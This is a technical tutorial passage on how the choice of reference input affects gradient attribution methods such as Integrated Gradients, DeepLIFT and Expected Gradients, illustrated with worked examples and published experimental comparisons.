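# Choosing the reference input for gradient attribution

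## What a gradient attribution measures and why it needs a reference input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how far that part raised or lowered the output. These parts, called features, are pixels in an image, columns in a table, or words or fragments of words in a text. Developers use the numbers to find out what a model relies on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine the data on single atoms with the data on pairs of atoms.

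An attribution describes the model, not the world, so a large attribution for a blood value does not mean that changing that value would change the patient's health. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that confusing the two is a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

Gradient attribution uses a model's derivatives to assign a signed number to each input feature, so it applies to any differentiable model, including neural networks. The input is a list of $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the model's output is a single number $f(x)$, the score. A classifier produces one score per class, so the user has to pick the class to explain, usually the one the model predicts. The score may be the class probability or the logit, which is the raw number the network computes before the softmax converts all the logits into probabilities.

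The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is also a list of $d$ numbers. Its $i$-th entry, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. For a linear model, $f(x) = c + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the gradient is the list of weights, and the product $w_i x_i$ is a sensible account of what feature $i$ contributed. A method called gradient × input does the same calculation for a neural network, multiplying each entry of the gradient at the input by the feature's value.

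### Where the gradient at the input fails

A network's gradient varies from point to point, and it can be zero at the input itself even when a feature contributed to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. The score rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, and the only feature must account for the whole increase. Yet the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and gradient × input are both zero. This flattening is called saturation.

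Removing features one at a time can also miss features that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a small network with two inputs, whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays there. At the input (1, 1), the gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Both tests suggest that neither input matters, yet setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier version of the same work, mentions recurrent networks as a practical case, since their memory units pass signals through functions whose gradients vanish.

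Saturation also occurs in full-sized image classifiers. A TensorFlow tutorial fades in a photograph of a fireboat from black in small steps and records at each step the probability that the Inception V1 network gives to the class "fireboat". The probability rises early, then largely flattens over the last 40 per cent of the fade, ending at about 0.4. A gradient taken only at the finished photograph therefore misses most of the rise. The softmax can cause part of this flattening, so *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains the logit instead of the probability. Using the logit helps only in part, since the two small functions above saturate without a softmax.

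A second problem is that gradient × input can jump when the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$. Just below $x = 10$, the output and gradient × input are both 0. At $x = 10.001$, the output has risen by only 0.001, but the gradient has jumped to 1 and gradient × input to 10.001.

In all these cases, the gradient still correctly measures the response to a very small change at the input, and at $x = 2$ that response is zero. But people usually want to explain a large difference, such as why the score is 1 when it could have been 0. This requires a second input to compare with the observed one, called the reference (or, in most papers, the baseline). Sundararajan and colleagues compare this use of a reference with ordinary blame, where we hold something responsible for an outcome by considering what would have happened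 without it. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose the reference by asking themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They count the lack of a reference as a limitation of the plain gradient, and they point out that gradient × input has an implicit one, because it is a first-order approximation to the change in score between an all-zero input and the observed input.

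### The path integral and completeness

Once there is a reference $x'$, the gradient comes back into use, provided one collects it along the whole way from $x'$ to $x$. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a smooth path of intermediate inputs, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. During a short time $dt$, feature $i$ moves by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$, and the score changes on that account by the partial derivative times this movement. Adding up these small changes gives the path integral of the gradient for feature $i$:

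$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The simplest path is the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. Each feature then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which one can take out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

This is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced and justified by a set of axioms. It multiplies the feature's change from reference to input by the average gradient along the line between them. For the saturating function above, with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the function's full increase. In the two-input network, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient with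 respect to each input is also 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each input receives an attribution of 1/2.

In both cases the attributions add up to the score gap, the model's score on the observed input minus its score on the reference. This property is called completeness, and it holds for every path. To see why, follow the score along the path as a function of time, $g(t) = f(\gamma(t))$. By the chain rule its rate of change is the sum of the features' separate contributions,

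$$g'(t) = \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side term by term gives $\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d$. The attributions therefore sum exactly to the score gap. Networks built from units like $\max(0, x)$ have kinks where no derivative exists, but the result still holds as long as the path crosses them only at isolated points.

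A computer approximates the integral with a sum. It evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results, and multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the score gap and raising $m$ if they do not. Zhang and colleagues measured this error on photographs of birds, using slightly curved paths. The total of the attributions missed the score gap by 19.3 per cent with 10 steps, 5.3 per cent with 50 and 1.3 per cent with 200. They took the gradient at the start of each step, so doubling the steps roughly halves the error. The error shrinks faster if the gradient is taken at the middle of each step. In their test of this on a simple sum of sines, doubling the steps cut the error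 to about a quarter.

Passing this check means that the arithmetic is right. Completeness holds for any reference, so the check can't show whether the reference was a good one.

### Two choices, and a running example

The formula for $\phi_i$ requires the user to choose a reference and a path. Sarpong and Commey treat these as separate questions, "Compared to what?" and "Along what trajectory?", and say a study should report its answers to both. Even a very small model can show how much the attribution depends on the reference.

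Suppose a model calculates a bill by multiplying the number of items, $x_1$, by the price of each, $x_2$, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. For the observed input (2, 1), the model's output is 2. The gradient at this input is (1, 2), so gradient × input attributes 2 to each feature. These attributions sum to 4, twice the model's output.

Now take Integrated Gradients with an arbitrary reference $(a, b)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which moves evenly from $b$ to 1 along the straight line and so has the average $(b+1)/2$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, with the average $(a+2)/2$. Multiplying each by the distance travelled gives

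$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(2-a)(b+1)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{(1-b)(a+2)}{2}.$$

The two add up to $2 - ab$, which is the score gap, as completeness requires.

| Reference $(a, b)$ | Score at the reference | Score gap | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
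| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows give attributions for the same score of the same model on the same input, and the score gap is 2 in each. When the reference is an empty order at no price, (0, 0), the number of items and the price each account for half the bill. When it is an empty order at the usual price, (0, 1), the whole bill is attributed to the number of items. When it is two items given away free, (2, 0), the whole bill is attributed to the price. All three attributions are correct, but each is for a different comparison, and someone who reads only "price: 0" without being told the reference cannot tell which comparison was made. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the same function at the input (1, 1), where the references (0, 0) and (1, 0) give attributions of (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1).

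The zeros in the table come from the factor $x_i - x_i'$. A feature that has the same value in the reference and the input gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it. The fourth row shows that attributions can also fall outside the range from 0 to the score gap. With three times the usual price as the reference, the price drops on the way to the input and receives −2, so the number of items receives 4 to keep the total at 2. Every reference of the form $(0, b)$ has a score of 0 and a score gap of 2, and varying $b$ can produce any two attributions that add up to 2. In this example, a rule such as "choose a reference on which the model scores zero" would therefore allow any of these splits.

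The attributions also depend on the path from the reference to the input. Suppose the reference is still (0, 0), but $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2 before $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1. While $x_1$ changes, the derivative with respect to it is $x_2 = 0$, so $x_1$ receives nothing and $x_2$ receives the full 2. In the opposite order, $x_1$ receives everything. The total is the same on both paths and on the straight line because it depends only on the endpoints. When the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, Zhang and colleagues prove that feature $i$ receives $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i')$ along any path. This attribution still depends on the reference value $x_i'$.

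The subject from here on is the reference. The path is the straight line unless a method brings its own.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Nobody knows the true attribution for a neural network, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Two standard tests for images come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). One is the deletion score. The tester ranks the pixels by attribution, then overwrites them with a constant such as black, starting with the highest-ranked, and reruns the model at each step until the whole image is overwritten. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's score against the fraction of pixels overwritten. Lower is better, because overwriting the pixels that matter should make the model's score fall quickly.

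Insertion reverses this procedure. The tester starts with an image stripped of its detail, restores the pixels in order of attribution, and again takes the area under the curve, but now a higher value is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy because patches restored on a plain canvas have sharp edges that can mislead a classifier; an oval patch, for instance, may pass for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also notes that deletion favours attributions concentrated on a few regions, while insertion favours more spread-out ones.

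In the running example, overwriting either feature with zero takes the score from 2 to 0, so the attributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) get the same deletion score even though they rank the features in opposite order.

Deletion scores from different papers are often on different scales. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the class probability, so the areas under their curves lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues plot the logit, which is unbounded, and report two scores, one with pixels replaced by zeros and one with pixels replaced by blurred versions.

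## From 2016: one fixed reference for every input

With a fixed reference, the user chooses one reference in advance, such as a black image, and compares every input with it. *Not Just a Black Box* did this in 2016 with a method called DeepLIFT. The method runs the network on the observed input and on the reference, and records each unit's activation, the number it passes to the next layer, in both runs. The difference between a unit's two activations, written $\delta$, is the quantity to explain. Working backward from the output, DeepLIFT divides each unit's $\delta$ among the units that feed into it. Because the shares add up to $\delta$ at every layer, those that reach the input features add up to the gap between the two runs' output scores.

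The user supplies only the reference input, and passing it through the network gives every unit's reference activation. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and say that a good one depends on knowledge of the field. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, they used an all-zero image because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, one of their options was to shuffle the letters of each sequence several times and average the results, which already meant using more than one reference.

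Integrated Gradients kept the explicit reference in 2017 but dropped DeepLIFT's rule for propagating attributions backward through the network. At each unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives the average slope between the reference and the input instead of the slope at a point. Such slopes do not in general obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that both compute $\max(0, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. The first subtracts the 1 before its first unit, and the second subtracts it afterwards. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (2, −1) for the first network and (1.5, −0.5) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

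### A neutral prediction and the black image

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the reference to represent the absence of whatever caused the prediction. They argue that most networks have a natural input for which the prediction is neutral, and that for object recognition this is the black image. A reference with a score near zero also makes the attributions easier to interpret. They add up to the difference between the input's score and the reference's score, which is then almost equal to the input's score, so the reader can ignore the reference.

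They also ask that the reference contain no signal at all, because they do not think a near-zero score is enough. Very slight changes to the pixels in a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that a network scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the reference for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions could show traces of the microscope and of the tampering. A black image contains no signal, but neither does an image of random noise. They prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly, which affects how the picture looks but not whether the attributions are right.

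For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a reference whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the network, are all zero. No real sentence has this representation. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. For its translation model, it kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set everything else to zero. From 2020, other methods required the reference to produce an exactly neutral prediction and searched for inputs that did.

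### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues found that they could not reliably test attributions by experiment, because a bad result might come from the model, the altered data or the attribution method. So they listed properties that any sensible method should have and looked for a method that has them all.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If the input and the reference differ in one feature only and have different scores, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. |
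| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the score gap. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | A feature on which the model does not depend receives zero. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they receive equal attributions. |

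Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms for any reference. The axioms either take the reference as given or do not involve it, so they provide no basis for choosing one. Symmetry preservation comes closest to providing one. In the running example, the bill is $x_1x_2$, and swapping the number of items and the price never changes it. For the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the axiom therefore requires equal attributions of 1/2. With (0, 1) as the reference, the two features start from different values, so the axiom does not apply and the number of items can receive the whole bill. To exclude (0, 1), an axiom would have to define what it means for an item or a price to be absent, and none of the six does.

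Sundararajan and colleagues also used the axioms to argue that Integrated Gradients has no real alternative. They claimed that path integrals of the gradient are the only attributions with implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. They allowed one exception, Shapley–Shubik, which averages over all the orders in which the features can change one at a time. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller along the straight line, while Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

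### The gap in the uniqueness claim

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first of these claims is false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken it from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on sharing a project's cost among its users. In that setting, more demand never lowers the cost, nobody's share is negative, the cost function is smooth and the reference is always zero demand. A neural network's score can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative.

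Without those restrictions, the axioms allow paths on which a feature overshoots its final value and comes back. One such path for the bill, from the reference (0, 0) to the input (2, 1), first raises the number of items from 0 to 3 while the price is 0, then raises the price to 1, and finally lowers the number of items from 3 to 2. The number of items gets an attribution of 0 from the first stage and −1 from the last, and the price gets 3 from the second. These add up to 2, as completeness requires, and the path also meets the other three conditions. Yet the number of items has a negative attribution, even though it rose overall and more items never make a bill smaller. This cannot happen on a monotone path, where each feature moves in only one direction, or with any average of monotone paths.

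Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. This axiom forbids negative attributions when the score never falls as features move from their reference values toward their observed values. For smooth models, they prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to remove the added function's contribution. They extend the result to networks with units like $\max(0, x)$, provided the paths do not run along the kinks.

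The same paper makes a smaller correction, that completeness implies sensitivity(a) only for monotone paths. On other paths, a feature that has the same value in the reference and the input can change along the way and receive an attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite work from 2021 that found other single paths satisfying all six axioms, though none as simple as the straight line. All these results concern the path, and the repaired theorem takes the reference as given.

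### Features that match the reference

With a black reference, every black pixel matches its reference value and so receives zero attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that may rely on black pixels to recognise a blackbird. Dark pixels lose most of their attribution too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.05 receives a twentieth of the attribution of a white pixel with the same average gradient.

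*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) is the fullest study of this problem. It examines attributions for Inception V4, which classifies photographs into 1,000 classes with more than 80 per cent accuracy. With a black reference, the attributions for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. Any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. In one sense the method is working as intended, because the reference represents missing features, which should not count as important, but real objects can also be black.

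Tabular data has the same problem. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, an all-zero reference gives it an attribution of zero, even though that level would be fatal. Zero is an extreme blood sugar measurement, so it is a poor way to represent a missing one.

One remedy is to compute attributions against both a black and a white reference and average them, as the TensorFlow tutorial does. Black pixels no longer automatically receive zero attribution, because they differ as much as possible from the white reference. But Sturmfels and colleagues ask which colours to average over, and why.

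### Shifting the inputs

A rule such as "all zeros" also depends on how the data happen to be coded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this with two networks that differ only in their coding. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is its list of weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Suppose someone adds the same list of numbers $m$ to every input and replaces the bias by $b - w \cdot m$. Then

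$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

so everything after this point in the network stays the same. The two networks give the same output for corresponding inputs, and they have the same gradients.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built its twin for values from −1 to 0 by setting $m = -1$ for every pixel. Both classify 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but maps from gradient × input differed, as did maps from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference. An all-zero image is black in the original coding and white in the shifted coding.

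When the reference was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, it moved with the shift and the two maps agreed. A second shift varied from pixel to pixel in a checkered-box pattern. The lowest value in the data then no longer stood for black everywhere, and the checkered pattern appeared in the map of a digit. The only reference tested for which the maps agreed under both shifts came from another method, PatternAttribution, which derives it from how the data vary.

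They conclude that an attribution method should respond to a change in the inputs only if the model does. The integral meets this requirement if the reference shifts by the same $m$ as the input. The difference $(x + m) - (x' + m)$ is still $x - x'$ and the gradients along the line are unchanged, so the attributions are identical for every $m$. The maps changed because the rule for the reference was based on raw numbers, regardless of what they represented.

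This can easily happen with the bill. Suppose a programmer stores the price as its difference from the usual price of 1, so that $u = x_2 - 1$, the bill is $x_1(u + 1)$, and the observed input (2, 1) becomes (2, 0). In the old coding, an all-zero reference meant no items at a price of 0, and each feature received an attribution of 1. In the new coding, it means no items at the usual price, and the attributions are 2 for the number of items and 0 for the price. Image classifiers often use a coding of this kind, because the software subtracts the average colour before passing the picture to the network. An all-zero input is then a flat grey, and black is a list of negative numbers. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data in a standard way, which removes the problem for simple shifts, but they warn that this does not guarantee reliable attributions under every transformation.

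### References for hidden layers

Researchers also use Integrated Gradients inside a network, to measure how much the units of one layer contributed to a later unit or to the final score. The features are then that layer's activations, and the reference is a list of activation values. Zero is a reasonable reference here because a unit that outputs $\max(0, z)$ gives zero when the pattern it detects is missing. Lundstrom and colleagues rely on this when they switch units off by setting them to zero.

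Biases make zero a less natural reference. Programmers often implement a bias as the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1. Someone who chooses zero as the reference then has to decide whether to set this constant to zero too. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, a - 1)$ and receives $a = 3$, so it outputs 2. If the constant stays at 1 in the reference, $a$ receives an attribution of 2. If the constant also goes to zero, $a$ receives 3 and the bias receives −1. The attributions total 2 either way, and the network provides no basis for choosing between them.

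The average activation over the training data is another candidate, but the average at one layer need not produce the average at the next. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, a)$, and $a$ is −1 for half of the data and 1 for the other half. The average of $a$ is 0, for which the unit outputs 0, but its average output is 1/2. Attributions computed one layer at a time would then use mismatched references, and their totals would not agree. Using zero as the reference at every layer causes the same problem in networks with sigmoid units, which output 1/2 for an input of 0.

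One can avoid the mismatch by choosing the reference at the input and passing it through the network, as DeepLIFT does. A method called conductance applies this idea to Integrated Gradients. It follows the straight line $\gamma(t)$ from the reference to the input and tracks the activation $H_j$ of each hidden unit along the way. If $G$ is the part of the network after the hidden layer, unit $j$ receives

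$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\big(H(\gamma(t))\big)\,\frac{d}{dt}H_j(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

The reference for the hidden layer is then $H(x')$, the layer's activation on the reference input. Lundstrom and colleagues note that an activation may rise and fall again along this path, so the overshooting paths that non-decreasing positivity rules out for inputs have a practical use inside the network. Conductance keeps the layers consistent, but the user still has to choose $x'$.

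### Blur, noise and the most distant image

If the reference is a single colour, pixels of that colour receive no attribution. To avoid this, the reference has to vary across the image. Sturmfels and colleagues tried several such references, each based on a different assumption about what a missing pixel looks like.

The maximum distance reference deals with the zeros by setting every pixel to the permitted value farthest from the observed one, so that no pixel matches its reference. Dark pixels become white and light pixels become black. However, the result resembles a crude negative of the photograph and still contains a lot of information about it, so it is hard to describe as an image with the object missing.

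Blurring the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing information, an idea Sturmfels and colleagues took from Fong and Vedaldi's earlier work on deleting parts of an image. It assumes that a missing pixel looks like the average of its surroundings. This favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under the blur and so receives little attribution. The inside of a large, evenly black shape stays black, so much of a blackbird's plumage would still receive little attribution, while its outline would stand out.

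References that use noise do not have this bias toward detail. The uniform reference gives each pixel a random value from the permitted range, which amounts to assuming that nothing is known about a missing pixel. The Gaussian reference adds random noise to the photograph, so a missing pixel is likely to have a value near the observed one. The user sets the strength of this noise, and the Gaussian reference approaches the uniform one as the noise gets stronger.

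In both cases, some random values will fall close to the observed ones, and those pixels will receive almost no attribution, whatever their importance. To reduce this effect, Sturmfels and colleagues average the attributions over many random draws. A deeper objection is that both kinds of noise treat pixels as independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Their last alternative averages over many training images instead of noise, so that a missing pixel takes the values it has in other real photographs.

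### What the tests could not settle

Judging these references by eye is risky because people tend to prefer maps that outline the object. To show why, Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner revealed the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99 per cent accurate, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Attributions averaged over training images highlighted the patch, but a simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a more convincing picture because it traced the digit.

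They then ran a version of the deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs and recorded what fraction of the original logit remained. They removed pixels in two ways, by filling in a mean value and by blurring. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

That last result suggests that a reference has an advantage when it resembles what the test substitutes for removed pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would also do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and whether training images would do better if it replaced them with parts of other photographs. They left both experiments to others. Until someone tests every reference with every way of removing pixels, a ranking from one such test may only show which reference is most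 like the replacement pixels.

Another weakness of removing single pixels is that the neighbouring pixels still reveal most of what was there. So they also removed a box of pixels around the centre of mass of each map. On this test all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Their explanation is that the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, where the centre of mass of a random map also lies.

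The comparison was also uneven because every method had 500 samples, although an average over random references needs more samples to settle than a single reference does. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledged that the strengths of the blur and Gaussian noise were somewhat arbitrary. When the score falls after pixels are removed, it may be because the pixels mattered or because the network was not trained on such damaged images. The intermediate images used by Integrated Gradients may also be unlike the training images. The paper does not name a best reference.

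### A measurement from 2026

The choice of reference still makes a large difference to measured performance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three references on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet18: all zeros, which they describe as a black image; an image filled with the average value of each colour channel; and a blurred copy of the photograph.

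DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better. The subtraction is meant to cancel distortions from editing the image. DiffID depends only on how the attributions rank the pixels, so it does not test their size or sign beyond that ranking.

Two of the compared methods replace the straight line with another path. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. The new method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, brings in the broad structure of the image before the fine detail.

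| DiffID by reference | All zeros | Channel mean | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Plain Integrated Gradients nearly doubles its score when a blurred copy of the input replaces the all-zero reference. Kim and colleagues present the table as evidence that their path is less sensitive to the reference, and its scores do vary least, by about 0.03 compared with 0.15 for the straight line. But the table also shows that a new path's advantage can depend heavily on the reference used in the comparison. Spectral Integrated Gradients leads the plain method by 0.189 with the all-zero reference and by only 0.010 with the blurred copy.

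The straight line also does best with the blurred copy, the guided path with the channel mean, and the spectral path with all zeros. These figures come from one classifier and one measure, and any blurring in the test may favor a blurred reference, as it did in 2020. Even so, the figures do not support the idea that one fixed reference is best for images in general, or that black is a safe default for plain Integrated Gradients.

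## From 2019: references sampled from a background distribution

A fixed reference gives zero attribution to every feature that matches it. One can avoid this by comparing the input with each of many real inputs and averaging the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced this method as Expected Gradients (EG) in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* and found an efficient way to compute it.

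The inputs used for comparison form the background distribution, or background, and usually come from the training data. Erion and colleagues argue that the data best represent not knowing a feature's value, because they contain the values it might have had. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 then differs from nearly every reference, so the fatal reading can receive a large attribution.

### From one reference to an average

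Let $D$ be the background and $r$ a reference drawn from it at random. Expected Gradients is the mean of Integrated Gradients over all such references:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[(x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha\right].$$

The number $\alpha$ is the position on the line from the reference ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$). Integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the same result as drawing $\alpha$ uniformly at random from that interval and taking the expected value. The two averages therefore merge into one:

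$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\right].$$

Completeness survives in a new form. For each reference, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, so their averages add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[f(x) - f(r)\big] = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\big[f(r)\big].$$

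The score gap is now the input's score minus the mean score over the background.

Most of the other axioms carry over just as easily. A feature on which the model does not depend receives zero for every reference, so its average is also zero, and linearity holds because an average is itself linear. Symmetry takes a slightly different form. Two features receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score, they have equal values in the input, and swapping them leaves the background distribution unchanged, even if no single reference has equal values for both. All these properties hold for any background, so they don't help in choosing one. Lundstrom and colleagues noted that the original axioms covered only single references, and they stated parallel axioms for distributions of references.

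In a linear model, the gradient is the constant $w_i$, so $\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i(x_i - \bar r_i)$, where $\bar r_i$ is the feature's mean over the background. A black pixel can now receive a large attribution, but a feature with exactly its average value receives zero. Zero is a reasonable attribution for explaining what makes this input unusual, but a poor one for explaining what the model relied on.

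### Averaging attributions and averaging references

Averaging the background first and using the result as a single reference would take less computation, but it gives different attributions in the running example. There, the bill is $x_1x_2$ and the observed input is (2, 1). Suppose the background has two equally likely references, (0, 1) and (2, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0) for the first and (0, 2) for the second, so Expected Gradients gives (1, 1). The mean of the two references is (1, 0.5), and Integrated Gradients with that mean as the reference gives (0.75, 0.75).

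| Comparison | Mean score of the references | Score gap | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG over (0, 1) and (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IG from their mean, (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EG over (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The totals already differ, because the bill for the mean order is 0.5 while both orders in the background cost nothing.

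The last row uses a background in which the number of items and the price are independent. Each feature has the same values as before, with the same mean and standard deviation, but every combination is equally likely. This is enough to change the attributions from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75). The formula for Integrated Gradients from an arbitrary reference $(a, b)$ shows why. Multiplying it out gives

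$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{2 + 2b - a - ab}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{2 + a - 2b - ab}{2}.$$

Only the product $ab$ depends on how the two features vary together. Its mean is the product of the two means plus the covariance $c$, so each feature's attribution equals its attribution from the mean reference, minus $c/2$. In the two-order background, the order with more items has the lower price, so $c = -0.5$ and each attribution rises by 0.25. In the independent background, $c = 0$.

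The same thing can happen with real data when someone builds a background by sampling each column of a table separately. Every column keeps its distribution, but the attributions change wherever the model combines features that are correlated in the data.

### The estimator and its sampling error

Because Expected Gradients is a single expectation, one can estimate it with one reference, one position and one gradient per draw:

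```
total = list of d zeros
repeat n times:
    r     = random reference from the background
    alpha = random number between 0 and 1
    z     = r + alpha * (x - r)
    g     = gradient of f at z
    total = total + (x - r) * g     (feature by feature)
return total / n
```

The result is correct on average for any $n$, and its typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the running example, a draw of (0, 1) contributes (2, 0) at every position on the line, and a draw of (2, 0) contributes (0, 2). Each feature's contribution therefore has a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error is about 0.45 with 5 draws and 0.07 with 200. Five draws can't give the correct answer of (1, 1), because they can't split evenly between two references. In three runs out of eight, one feature receives at least 1.6 and the other at most 0.4.

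Yet the attributions add up to exactly 2 in every run. Comparing their sum with the score gap shows when Integrated Gradients has used too few steps, but here it can miss a large sampling error. It is better to check how much the contributions vary from draw to draw.

This variation has two sources. If $G_i$ is what a single draw contributes to feature $i$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_i) = \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(x; r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(G_i \mid r)\big].$$

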